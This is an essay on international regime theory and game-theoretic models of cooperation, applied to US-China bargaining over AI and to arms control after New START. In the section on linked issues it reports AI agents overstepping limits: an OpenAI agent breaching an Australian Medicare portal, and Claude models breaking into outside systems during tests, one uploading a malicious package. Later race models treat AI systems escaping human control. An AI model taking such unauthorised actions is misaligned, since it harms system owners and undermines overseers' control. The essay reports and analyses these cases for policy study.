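Keohane himself raised the objection that a regime may be useful without having been created for that use. Private property may help people coordinate, but Rousseau and Marx could still be right that people invented it to exploit others. The usefulness of an existing institution also doesn't prove that no other could have done as well.

Biologists and economists can often fill this gap with selection. Harmful mutations and badly run firms tend to disappear, so the survivors look well designed even if nobody designed them. States rarely disappear, so Keohane has to rely on foresight instead. He argues that governments create a regime because they expect it to have certain effects. On this account, oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency because they expected it to make their supplies more secure and to strengthen their alliances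 with the United States.

Haggard and Simmons thought that this made the theory little different from an old-fashioned explanation by interests. They were partly right, but Keohane does specify which interests matter, namely easier bargaining and better information, and researchers can look for them in the record. Haggard and Simmons proposed a suitably strict test. The analyst has to show that governments acted as they did because of benefits that only the regime provided, or that it provided more efficiently than the alternatives, or because its rules put their reputations at stake. Showing that the regime exists and does something useful is not enough. The theory could fail this test for a regime's origin and still pass it for the regime's survival. For instance, three countries might set up a joint venture against a threat from a fourth and keep it afterwards for its side benefits.

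Demand can also exist without supply. In April 1975 the industrial OECD countries agreed on a fund that would have spread the risk of lending to members in difficulty, but they never put it into effect. Haggard and Simmons complained that functional theories are better at predicting when states will want a regime than when they will get one, and do not explain why some areas have regimes and others have none. Keohane had conceded much of this, since he offered demand as half of an explanation and wrote that organisational problems may prevent even strongly desired regimes.

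The gap between the need for regimes and their supply is likely to be widest in security. Rivalry makes regimes scarce there, and Jervis points out two further obstacles: mistakes are hard to recover from, and states find it difficult to tell how much security they have or need. These two problems also make reliable information more valuable, so a strong need for a regime is no evidence that one is about to appear.

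Keohane argued that, if states want agreements, they will want regimes more when information is costly. In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), Arthur Stein called this formulation too imprecise because it takes the wish for agreements as given. It leaves unclear whether a need for information can create that wish, or whether an arrangement that merely reassures states with harmonious interests counts as a regime. Stein describes cases, such as extradition treaties, in which reassurance is enough because each state will choose the outcome they all prefer once it knows what the others want.

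In a prisoner's dilemma, learning a rival's preferences only confirms that it would like to cheat. Learning what the rival is doing is more useful because it lets a state respond, and a rival that expects a response has less reason to cheat. Stein likewise holds that cooperation in such situations requires ways to monitor cheating and ensure compliance. The objection therefore does not defeat Keohane's theory, but it does rule out the simple version in which more communication produces more cooperation.

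Susan Strange went further in *Cave! hic dragones* (1982), criticising the whole study of regimes as a fad that was imprecise, biased towards order, too static and too focused on states. Haggard and Simmons saw a similar bias in Keohane's theory, because speaking of market failure suggests that the remedy will benefit everyone. The World Bank might be a sensible response to failures in international capital markets or, as the Marxist writer Cheryl Payer argued, an instrument of Northern control. Both accounts explain the Bank by what it does. Haggard and Simmons also cite Vinod Aggarwal's study of the textile trade, in which the rules occasionally kept protectionists in rich countries from getting what they wanted, but stronger states frequently ignored the rules.

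Keohane's theory allows for unfair regimes, but it does not predict how unequal a bargain will be. In the Coase example, the laundry might pay anything between $10,000 and $20,000, and the theory gives no reason to expect one figure over another. Strange proposed instead to study the overlapping bargains among governments, companies and markets that determine who gets what. Her advice is useful for AI because companies hold much of the information that governments would need.

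### Linked issues and missing information in AI

The United States and China could bargain over at least six connected AI issues: incidents, cyberattacks, biological misuse, chips, the copying of models and military use. An AI system's escape during a test may look like a cyberattack. Sharing the results of tests for biological misuse helps other governments prepare but also reveals what a model can do. Inspectors checking chips at a data centre may learn about military work there. A country that cannot buy chips has more reason to copy foreign models, because copying takes less computing power than developing its own.

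Issue density therefore seems high, and the technology changes fast enough that negotiators would have to keep revising their agreements. If each of the six issues needed one agreement and one revision, the two governments would face twelve bargains. At the bargaining costs used earlier, and ignoring the links between issues, the total would be 120 units for separate bargains or 78 within a regime. A regime would be worth having even if its rules were fairly hard to negotiate. But the links also give each government more ways to hold up an agreement, for instance by refusing to discuss incidents until the other side moves on chips. If the governments can keep incident warnings separate, a simple agreement will be enough for those.

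Bureaucratic divisions are another obstacle. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers export controls on chips, while the Pentagon decides how the armed forces use AI. A trade of chip access for military restraint would therefore require Commerce to give something up so that the Pentagon could accept a limit it may not want. Negotiations covering both subjects would help only if they included someone senior enough to overrule both departments.

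Several incidents in 2026 showed how little governments knew. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but the delay matters because Australia is a close American ally, and a rival of the United States could hardly expect to hear sooner.

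*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A government whose networks were breached this way would have struggled to tell a botched test from a deliberate attack unless the developer came forward, and even then it would have had to decide whether to believe the explanation.

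A government could also make the reverse mistake and take an ordinary failure for an attack. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the country. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or that the failures were linked, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026). Had Washington suspected China, it would have had little reason to believe a denial from Beijing, since an attacker would have denied it too. This is the used-car problem again, and a record of accurate warnings is one of the few things that could make such a denial credible.

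Accusations of model copying raise a similar difficulty. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train a competitor, a technique called distillation. The accusing company has records of how customers used its model, and the accused company knows what it trained on. Neither government can settle the matter without this evidence, which the companies have commercial reasons to keep private. A rule against copying would also have to define the offence, since ordinary customers collect model outputs too, and a few may train on them without meaning to build a rival.

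Secrecy raises the demand for a regime in one way and lowers it in another. The less governments know, the more they would gain from a reliable source of information. But Keohane also expects demand to depend on how well a regime informs its members, and a regime that relies on secretive members may have little information to pass on. China's closed decision-making makes its promises harder to assess. American policy is easier to follow from outside, but the government may not know what American laboratories are doing. In that case it cannot vouch for them, and even a sincere promise would be irresponsible in Keohane's sense, because the government could not make sure it was kept.

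The demand for incident warnings should survive this secrecy better than the demand for limits on training. A government that knows a test has gone wrong usually wants others to believe it was an accident, so it has a reason to share evidence. With limits on training, a cheating state would try to hide what its rival most needed to know, and each side's reports about itself would do little to reassure the other. By Haggard and Simmons's test, the 2026 incident channel will have proved useful if it carries warnings that the two governments would not have sent, or would not have believed, through ordinary diplomacy.

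## Why regimes change later than the balance of power

Keohane argued that hegemonic stability theory could not explain why regimes lag behind changes in the distribution of power, why some institutions last longer than others in the same policy area, or why there were few regimes under British leadership.

The third charge is the weakest, because Britain may never have been a hegemon, and if it wasn't, the theory roughly predicts a shortage of regimes. The second is harder to answer, because Bretton Woods collapsed in the early 1970s while the International Monetary Fund, which governments had founded to oversee it, survived. The distribution of power was the same for both, so it cannot explain why only one lasted. The charge about lags has the most evidence behind it and matters most for anyone hoping for a new regime soon.

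### How late the changes came

The best evidence of lags comes from the three periods in Krasner's 1976 study of trade that did not fit the theory. Krasner called the whole pattern "out of phase" because states mostly did adopt the expected policies, but decades after the shift in power that should have produced them.

By 1913 Britain's share of world trade was only 1.2 times the American share. According to Krasner's argument, Britain should have begun to reconsider free trade, but it kept its markets open. Between 1900 and 1913 trade grew faster than national income in every major trading state except the United States. Krasner's simplest explanation is that a burst of European lending, which London's financial institutions still made easy, paid for the extra goods. Britain raised tariffs in 1931 and abandoned free trade for good in 1932, about fifty years after its lead had peaked.

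The United States was slow to adapt its policy to its growing power. By 1928 its output was more than three times that of the next largest economy, yet it raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, which set off a wave of protection elsewhere. It also refused to treat war debts and German reparations as connected, although American loans to Germany helped finance both. In 1933 President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold just before an international conference meant to stabilise currencies. The first real change came with the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, under which the United States made treaties with 27 countries before 1945. These treaties cut the duties concerned by 44 per cent on average, but from such a high level that the effect was limited.

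American reluctance may not fully explain this. In 1928 the American share of world trade was only 26 per cent larger than Britain's, while Britain's lead in the late nineteenth century was about 100 per cent. Krasner did not settle whether the United States was big enough to open the world economy, but he observed that it made little effort to do so.

After 1960 the American lead shrank, with income per person going from twice that of the nearest rival to 1.3 times by 1972. Congress nevertheless passed a very liberal trade act in 1962, a successful round of tariff cuts followed, and a protectionist bill, Burke-Hartke, failed. Krasner saw no basic turn away from openness, despite exceptions such as a four-month surcharge of 10 per cent on imports in 1971. The monetary rules broke down sooner. Persistent payments deficits forced the United States to stop converting dollars into gold in 1971,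 as *A Really Big Question* recounts, and this ended the Bretton Woods system.

| Shift in power | Policy or rule | When it changed | Approximate lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British lead shrinks after 1880 | British free trade | 1931–32 | 50 years |
| United States takes the lead after 1918 | American protection | 1934, and more fully with GATT in 1947 | 15 to 30 years |
| American lead shrinks after 1960 | Dollar convertible into gold | 1971 | 10 years |
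| American lead shrinks after 1960 | American support for open trade | No clear change by 1976 | More than 15 years |

### Why an old regime can outlive its conditions

In earlier work with Joseph Nye, Keohane attributed such delays to inertia, arguing that networks and institutions are hard to remove once they exist. He later admitted that this explanation, which named the delay without identifying its cause, was "essentially ad hoc".

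A better explanation came from the economics of cartels. Williamson (1965), in *A Dynamic Theory of Interfirm Behavior*, modelled cooperation among a few large rival firms. As Keohane describes the model, firms cooperate more when they communicate well and when past cooperation has benefited them, and they communicate more when they are already cooperating. The group therefore tends to settle at either a high or a low level of cooperation and communication. Only a large change in outside conditions can move it from one level to the other. The firms need much better conditions to reach the high level than to stay there.

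Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 measures how favourable conditions are for a regime, and governments cooperate if conditions and the information they get from any existing regime add up to at least 0.7. Without a regime, conditions alone must reach 0.7. The information from a working regime adds 0.3, so the regime lasts until conditions fall below 0.4. At 0.5, an old regime survives, since 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, but a new one does not form. The table shows two states over five periods.

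| Period | Conditions | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | No regime forms |
| 2 | 0.7 | A regime forms |
| 3 | 0.5 | The regime survives |
| 4 | 0.3 | The regime collapses |
| 5 | 0.5 | No new regime forms |

Conditions are identical in periods 1, 3 and 5, so knowing the conditions alone is not enough to tell whether there was a regime. The example also shows how long the lag could be. If conditions worsened by 0.05 a year after the regime formed, the regime would fail in the seventh year. A regime that added only 0.1 would fail in the third.

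Keohane thought governments highly valued the postwar economic regimes because their officials learned about other governments through them. This demand could outweigh the growing difficulty of supplying the regimes, at least for a time, so he expected a long lag between the decline of American power and change in the regimes. The argument also helps answer the second charge, since institutions that inform their members well should outlast those that don't. But Keohane only judged it "reasonable to suppose" that a model of cartels also applies to states, and did not test this.

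The mechanism explains why regimes collapse late much better than why they form late. It explains why middling conditions may not be enough to start a regime, but not why governments would wait once conditions were good enough, because before a regime exists there are no networks or records to slow change. Conditions between the wars may never have reached the equivalent of 0.7, which would explain the delay, but nobody has measured them, and the same explanation is available whenever a regime fails to appear.

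### Why new regimes are slow to form

States that want to cooperate must first agree on terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that when governments expect to deal with each other for many years, an agreement is easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. They have more to lose by cheating, but they will also have to live with the terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones.

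In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, and each waits for the other to give in. Suppose each state's preferred deal is worth 1 a year more to it than the other deal. Each year without an agreement leaves it 5 worse off than accepting the deal it likes less. A state that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year values a permanent gain of 1 a year at 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10. Waiting means losing 5 a year for a chance to gain 10, so a state is indifferent between waiting and giving in when its rival gives in at a rate of 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 a year. In equilibrium both states give in at that rate. The two rates add up to 1 a year, so agreement takes one year on average.

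If the states discount by only 5 per cent a year, the prize rises to 20 while the loss from waiting is still 5 a year. Each side is then half as likely to give in at any moment, so the average delay doubles. In general, the average delay is g ÷ (d × (k₁ + k₂)), where g is the yearly gain from getting the better deal, d is the discount rate, and k₁ and k₂ are each state's loss from a year of waiting.

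| Discount rate | Value of winning | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5 | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 20 | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 50 | 5 years | 18% |

These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and in others one side may concede at the start. The delay also depends on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If governments could propose any compromise and knew each other's limits, they would agree at once in most bargaining models. Delay can return when they don't know those limits, because a state can hold out to show that it is able to wait.

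Governments should therefore find it harder to create a regime the stronger and more lasting they expect it to be. States have more reason to haggle over a border, which they expect to last, than central banks have when they want to steady a currency for a few weeks. Some border disputes go on for generations. A third party can shorten the bargaining, since a state that holds out risks being left out of a deal between the others. France and Germany used this threat against Britain during the negotiations over the European single market.

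Trade talks fit the argument well. In the 1960s, governments made the concessions that completed the Kennedy Round only just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. Two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies.

Fearon's most ambitious case is the early Cold War. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in a memo that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting much in return. Fearon takes this as a decision to bear the cost of an arms race to get better terms later. Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials simply preferred the race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. The memo supports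 Fearon's reading, but it is hard to tell a government that is holding out for better terms from one that wants no deal. Fearon adds that governments won't bargain seriously if they expect an agreement to be unenforceable, so a lack of progress has at least three possible causes.

Krasner looked for the cause of delay inside states. When Britain opened its grain market in 1846, the policy enriched exporters and the City of London and eventually ruined many of the farmers who would have supported protection. Decades later, when Britain might have gained from changing its policy, the winners were strong enough to prevent it. International banking houses dominated the Bank of England's board, and monetary policy continued to serve the world economy more than the domestic one. In the United States, a century of tariffs had built industries that depended on them. Congressional committees decided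 tariff policy and gave nearly every such industry a hearing, and when two groups disagreed, the committees tended to raise duties for both. Unlike Keohane's mechanism, this one explains the late collapse and late creation of regimes equally well.

Krasner argues that it usually takes a crisis to break these groups' hold. Britain repealed its grain duties during the potato famine of the 1840s. Congress gave the presidency more power over tariffs after the Depression, and the United States took up world leadership after six years of total war. In Fearon's terms, a crisis could speed up agreement by making it more harmful to go without one. If the yearly loss in the example rose from 5 to 10, the average delay at a 10 per cent discount rate would fall from a year to six months.

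Crises make governments readier to change policy, but they don't determine the direction of the change. The First World War and the Depression destroyed the nineteenth-century economic order long before anyone replaced it, and the hard times of the 1870s pushed Europe towards tariffs.

### Whether the lag can be tested

If the theory allows any length of lag between a shift in power and a change in the regime, no evidence can count against it, because a regime that hasn't changed can always be explained as one that will change later.

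In the British case, the length of the lag depends on which event one counts as the regime change. Germany's tariff of 1879 came a year before British power peaked by Krasner's measures, while Britain's own general turn to protection came half a century after the peak. In the American case, there may have been no lag. American decline largely stopped around 1970, and Nye, whom *A Really Big Question* quotes, called the decline the "vanishing World War II effect". If American power was only returning to normal from an extraordinary height, and was still enough to lead, then the survival of open trade needs no special explanation.

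A researcher could make the idea testable by fixing in advance how to measure power, how long a lag may last, and which regimes should end first. Keohane's version meets the last requirement, since it implies that regimes with regular procedures, norms of honesty and close contact among officials should last longest. Krasner's version implies instead that a regime will last as long as the groups it has enriched control policy. These predictions differ for a regime that gives governments good information but has no wealthy constituency behind it, a description that fits arms control fairly closely.

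### New START and the American withdrawals

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles, and provided for inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. It expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that this left the two countries, for the first time since the 1970s, with no formal arms control treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new one.

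Keohane's mechanism accounts for part of this. Inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so by the end the treaty was giving each side far less information than before. But the war in Ukraine had also made general conditions much worse, and we can't tell from this case how much each factor contributed.

Unusually, the treaty's limits ended well before the balance of power had shifted, because Washington expected it to shift. Russia was still America's nuclear equal when the treaty lapsed. China was gaining but remained a long way behind. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* gives it just over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. According to Kommersant, the United States passed up a Russian offer to keep the limits for the time being because it did not want to restrict itself while China was building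 up.

The expiry date mattered too. The treaty allowed one extension, and the two governments used it in 2021. After that, they needed a new agreement to keep the limits, which in the earlier example means meeting the 0.7 needed to build a regime instead of the 0.4 needed to keep one. A 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war has no end date and is still in force, along with a few similar Cold War accords. It is also much less restrictive, since it doesn't limit either side's arsenal. Keohane's second charge applies here as well, because the same two powers kept one set of rules and lost the other.

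Replacing the treaty has been slow. A few days before it expired, President Trump said, "We'll just do a better agreement" (Averre, 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, with little agreement about what should follow. In September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that talks should already have begun because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

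The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that officials had low hopes of any major deal. The leaders pledged further dialogue but agreed to no limits. The United States wants China included, China wants the other two to make large cuts first, and Russia wants British and French weapons taken into account. This resembles Fearon's contest of waiting, except that there are three parties and one or more of them may prefer no limits at all.

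The American withdrawals are a poor example of regimes changing later than the balance of power. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. He had moved to leave both in his first term, and President Biden reversed both decisions in 2021. American power did not shift back and forth in step with these decisions, so changes of government explain them far better. Haggard and Simmons had criticized rational-choice theories for leaving out domestic politics, which is a serious omission in this case. The withdrawals do support Keohane in one respect, since neither arrangement collapsed when its most powerful member left.

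### How little AI inherits

The theories of lag mostly give reason for optimism about regimes that already exist. GATT had decades of established procedures and working relationships among officials to help it survive a bad period. The United States and China have nothing comparable for AI. Their 2026 dialogue and incident channel are too new to have produced many such procedures or relationships, and China's closed decision-making limits how fast these can develop. If conditions for an AI regime are at something like 0.5, Keohane's mechanism gives no reason to expect one to form.

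Small arrangements may still make larger ones more likely. For example, if an incident channel gave each government enough reliable information to add 0.1, limits on training could become possible at 0.6. Officials would have to use the channel often enough to learn about one another, so a hotline reserved for emergencies would not work.

Both governments also have reasons to hold out. A Chinese negotiator can point to Epoch AI's forecast that the American advantage in chip memory will shrink, and an American negotiator can point to its forecast that Nvidia's chips will pull further ahead in computing power per gigabyte. Higher stakes prolong the bargaining, because in Fearon's model the average delay is proportional to the difference between the better deal and the worse one. If governments believed that the terms of an AI agreement would settle which of them leads for decades, they might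 bargain for years, even though the technology changes within months.

A short agreement would give governments less to fight over. Growth in compute shortens the useful life of any limit on training anyway, so they might as well negotiate one that lasts a year. But governments are more tempted to cheat when they expect an agreement to end soon. When the year is up, they could also be in the same position as the United States and Russia when New START expired in February 2026, having to rebuild an arrangement they might have been able to keep. They could reduce that risk by having the agreement continue unless one of them objects.

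Governments may need an AI accident to overcome these delays, as they needed a depression and a war to open world trade. But relying on an accident would be a bad plan. It might lead each side to blame the other and race harder. One state could also gain a decisive lead in secret, without any accident to warn its rival.

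## Which kind of cooperation problem AI rivalry is

The danger of a secret lead depends partly on whether governments want to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma they always do, but Duncan Snidal warned in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) against treating that game as the only cooperation problem. Rivals can also fail to cooperate because they cannot agree on which of several acceptable arrangements to adopt, or because each would comply but doubts that the other will.

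Arthur Stein had already drawn the main distinction in *Coordination and collaboration*, an article he later reprinted in a book. The book's opening chapter, *Realism, Liberalism, and Strategic Choice* (1990), argues that realists and liberals each generalise from one extreme: realists from situations where whatever helps one state hurts the other, and liberals from situations where each state's best choice also suits the other. Regimes belong to the cases in between, where governments acting separately do worse than they could by deciding together.

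### Collaboration and coordination

Stein uses "collaboration" for cases in which both sides want an outcome that neither will stick to, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The rules must then define exactly what counts as cheating, and each side must be able to spot it at once. The SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons in the 1970s, had detailed provisions of this kind. So did the International Coffee Agreement, which divided the market among exporters who could each gain by selling more than their share.

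"Coordination" covers cases with several stable outcomes, where the danger is that states fail to settle on the same one. Stein's example is international air traffic control, where every control centre must have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who don't know the local language. A Mexican pilot may speak Spanish to controllers in Madrid, but a pilot and controller who share no other language use English. No one has to check that pilots comply, because a pilot who can't talk to controllers is the first to be put in danger.

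Governments may still disagree about which outcome to choose. Suppose two states need a common technical standard and each prefers its own. As before, 4 is the best outcome, 1 is the worst, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A uses A's standard** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Once both states use A's standard, B's payoff would fall from 3 to 2 if it went back to its own. Stein calls such arrangements self-enforcing because a state that departs from them hurts itself immediately, whatever others do in response. (Other writers also use the word for agreements that states keep because they fear later retaliation.) A state may still threaten to leave, but it does so openly, to push the other towards the outcome it prefers.

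The hard part is therefore choosing the standard, since each state waits for the other to give in, as in Fearon's model. One solution is to let the same state win every time, which Stein compares to a traffic rule that Cadillacs go first and Volkswagens wait. Another is to let the winner depend on circumstances, as when the car on the right goes first.

A coordination problem can also turn into a harder kind of problem. For decades, countries claimed unused radio frequencies and registered them, which worked while frequencies were plentiful. As the number of countries grew, the band filled up, and some latecomers preferred jamming a frequency to having none. They called for planned allocation, which would have had to restrain the countries already broadcasting.

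### Assurance and chicken

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each state prefers mutual compliance to any other outcome, so it races only if it expects the other to race.

| | B complies | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The extradition treaties that Stein describes are an example. In the early nineteenth century, states began to pass laws listing the offences for which they would hand over fugitives. Some states accepted an informal promise of reciprocity, but others worried that politics might interfere when a case came up and insisted on the reassurance of a treaty.

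Stein considered it enough in such cases to know what the other side wants, but that condition is hard to meet. With these payoffs, a state should comply only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to comply, and a state that wants above all to avoid its worst outcome will race.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers speeding towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both states, so if one races, the other would rather give way than race too.

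| | B complies | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was much like a game of chicken. Each superpower wanted the other to back down, but both preferred retreat to nuclear war. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, while the United States promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Stein observes that chicken has two kinds of solution. The players can settle which of them gives way, and this needs no policing. They can also agree that both will hold back, but that agreement needs policing because each could still gain by breaking it. The game is dangerous because a state can gain by convincing its rival that it will not back down.

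### When repetition sustains compliance

States that expect to meet again can sometimes escape the prisoner's dilemma without an enforcer. Keohane relies on Robert Axelrod, who showed that a simple strategy called tit for tat does well in many settings. A player using it begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The strategy works only if the players care enough about the future. A player that never retaliates invites cheating.

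To see how much they must care, treat the ranks in the original prisoner's dilemma as amounts, so that T = 4, C = 3 and R = 2. Suppose both states comply until one cheats, after which both race for good. Let d, the discount factor, be what a state would accept now in place of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Complying for ever is worth C ÷ (1 − d). Cheating brings T once and R in every later round, which is worth T + dR ÷ (1 − d). Complying is at least as good if

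d ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − R) = (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.5.

This assumes the victim discovers the breach after one round. If the breach stays hidden for n rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them, and dⁿ rather than d must reach 0.5.

| Rounds before discovery | Lowest d at which a state complies |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Faster detection therefore has the same effect as greater patience, and it is probably easier to arrange. Keohane adds that governments can usually take back a concession when they find that a partner has reneged, which works similarly to repetition. This helps only if they find out before the damage is permanent.

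Stein doubted that the argument applied to security at all. It requires the game to continue indefinitely, but states can disappear, so their leaders assume the game may end. If both sides knew which round was the last, each would cheat in it, since no punishment could follow. They would then have no reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the start. Keohane cites Russell Hardin's reply that real players facing a long series of rounds would not reason this way.

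An uncertain end does less harm than a known one, but it still makes states less patient. Suppose a state would have a d of 0.9 if the game were certain to continue, but the game has a 30 per cent chance of ending after each round. Its effective d is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is enough to sustain cooperation if discovery takes one round but not if it takes two, since 0.63² is about 0.40.

In a race with a final winner, cheating can also end the game. Suppose a hidden breach has a chance w of winning the race outright, after which the cheater keeps T for ever. The condition for cooperation becomes dⁿ ≥ 0.5 ÷ (1 − w). If w is 0.2 and discovery takes three rounds, d must be at least about 0.85. If w is 0.5 or more, no value of d below 1 is high enough, because the cheater too often wins before the other side can retaliate. Repetition can therefore protect an agreement on advanced AI only if a secret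 breach is unlikely to be decisive before the other side notices it.

### Models of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race in 2016. In it, teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes the model as a foundational account of how capability, enmity and uncertainty affect precautions, but says it leaves out the players' reasons for investing in the race. The model also assumes that the harm from a catastrophe can't exceed the gain from winning, which rules out one of the main reasons a state might stop.

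It also found that knowing more about a rival's progress could make disaster more likely, which is a problem for anyone who favours openness. A team that learns its rival is close has the most to gain from cutting corners. In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects what players spend on safety. Abraham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that changing what players know can promote cooperation. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) group it with the older model as showing that races are hardest to avoid when the rivals are nearly level, and that restraint becomes easier when the winner gains less.

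Hidden progress can be dangerous too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances more slowly. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium in the main analysis. Both racing and mutual pacing are possible at moderate risk, and only pacing is possible at high risk. Pacing is harder to sustain if capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The model is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

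The two findings about information are compatible. In the 2016 model, players choose once, so information about a rival can change the precautions they take but cannot help them punish it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, players choose repeatedly, and their restraint depends on being able to respond to what a rival does. Governments therefore need to know whether a rival has broken a limit more than they need to know exactly how good its systems are.

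### How beliefs about catastrophe change the game

If leaders think the danger is small, they may be in the game called deadlock rather than a dilemma. In deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither wants an agreement. Suppose two firms start level with each other and with safety research, and their profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, mutual racing leaves them better off than mutual restraint unless the effective risk of disaster exceeds 5 per cent a year.

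*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with the same property. In each round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is better only if the unsafe pair's risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent, since 68 × 0.87 is roughly 59. Even then, the unsafe choice earns more in every round.

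Roussel and colleagues give formulas that show the later changes. In their model, two states each decide whether to pause, which counts as complying, or to race towards superintelligence. A system built by a racing state has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, which are thin evidence for such an important number. A safe win is worth 1. Let K be the harm from losing control, which both states suffer, and W the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if the loser does as well as the winner. The table applies their formulas to equal rivals, with their low setting for technological uncertainty.

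| K | W | T | C | R | S | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.41 | Assurance |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Assurance |
| 12 | 1 | −0.78 | 0.50 | −1.38 | −1.29 | Pausing is always better |

With W at 1, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when K reaches about 1.6, and once K passes about 8.9 a state should pause even if its rival races. Between these values it is an assurance game, in which a state should pause only if it is sure enough that its rival will too. It must be at least 79 per cent sure when K is 2, 31 per cent when K is 4, and 3 per cent when K is 8. We therefore learn little from calling AI rivalry an assurance game unless we also know how sure each state must be that the other will pause.

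Unequal rivals may face different incentives. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. If K is 2, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard by racing, whatever the other does. This example suggests that the laggard may be harder to persuade to pause, because pausing reduces its chance of winning by more than it reduces the leader's. Participants in the American debate, by contrast, usually treat the United States as the party that would sacrifice most by stopping.

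In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude that AI rivalry is an assurance game, using argument instead of a formula. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the best humans across all cognitive work.) They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind and revise them one at a time. They stress that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

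| Step in the argument | T | C | R | S | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous than advocates admit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation has large benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Assurance |

They lower R because an AI race could cause several kinds of catastrophe, including loss of control, misuse, and a preventive war by the losing side. Solving the technical problem of control would not prevent all of these. Some remedies, such as legislation and diplomacy, take longer than a race allows. Safety research also loses much of its value if nobody can slow down when a test reveals a danger.

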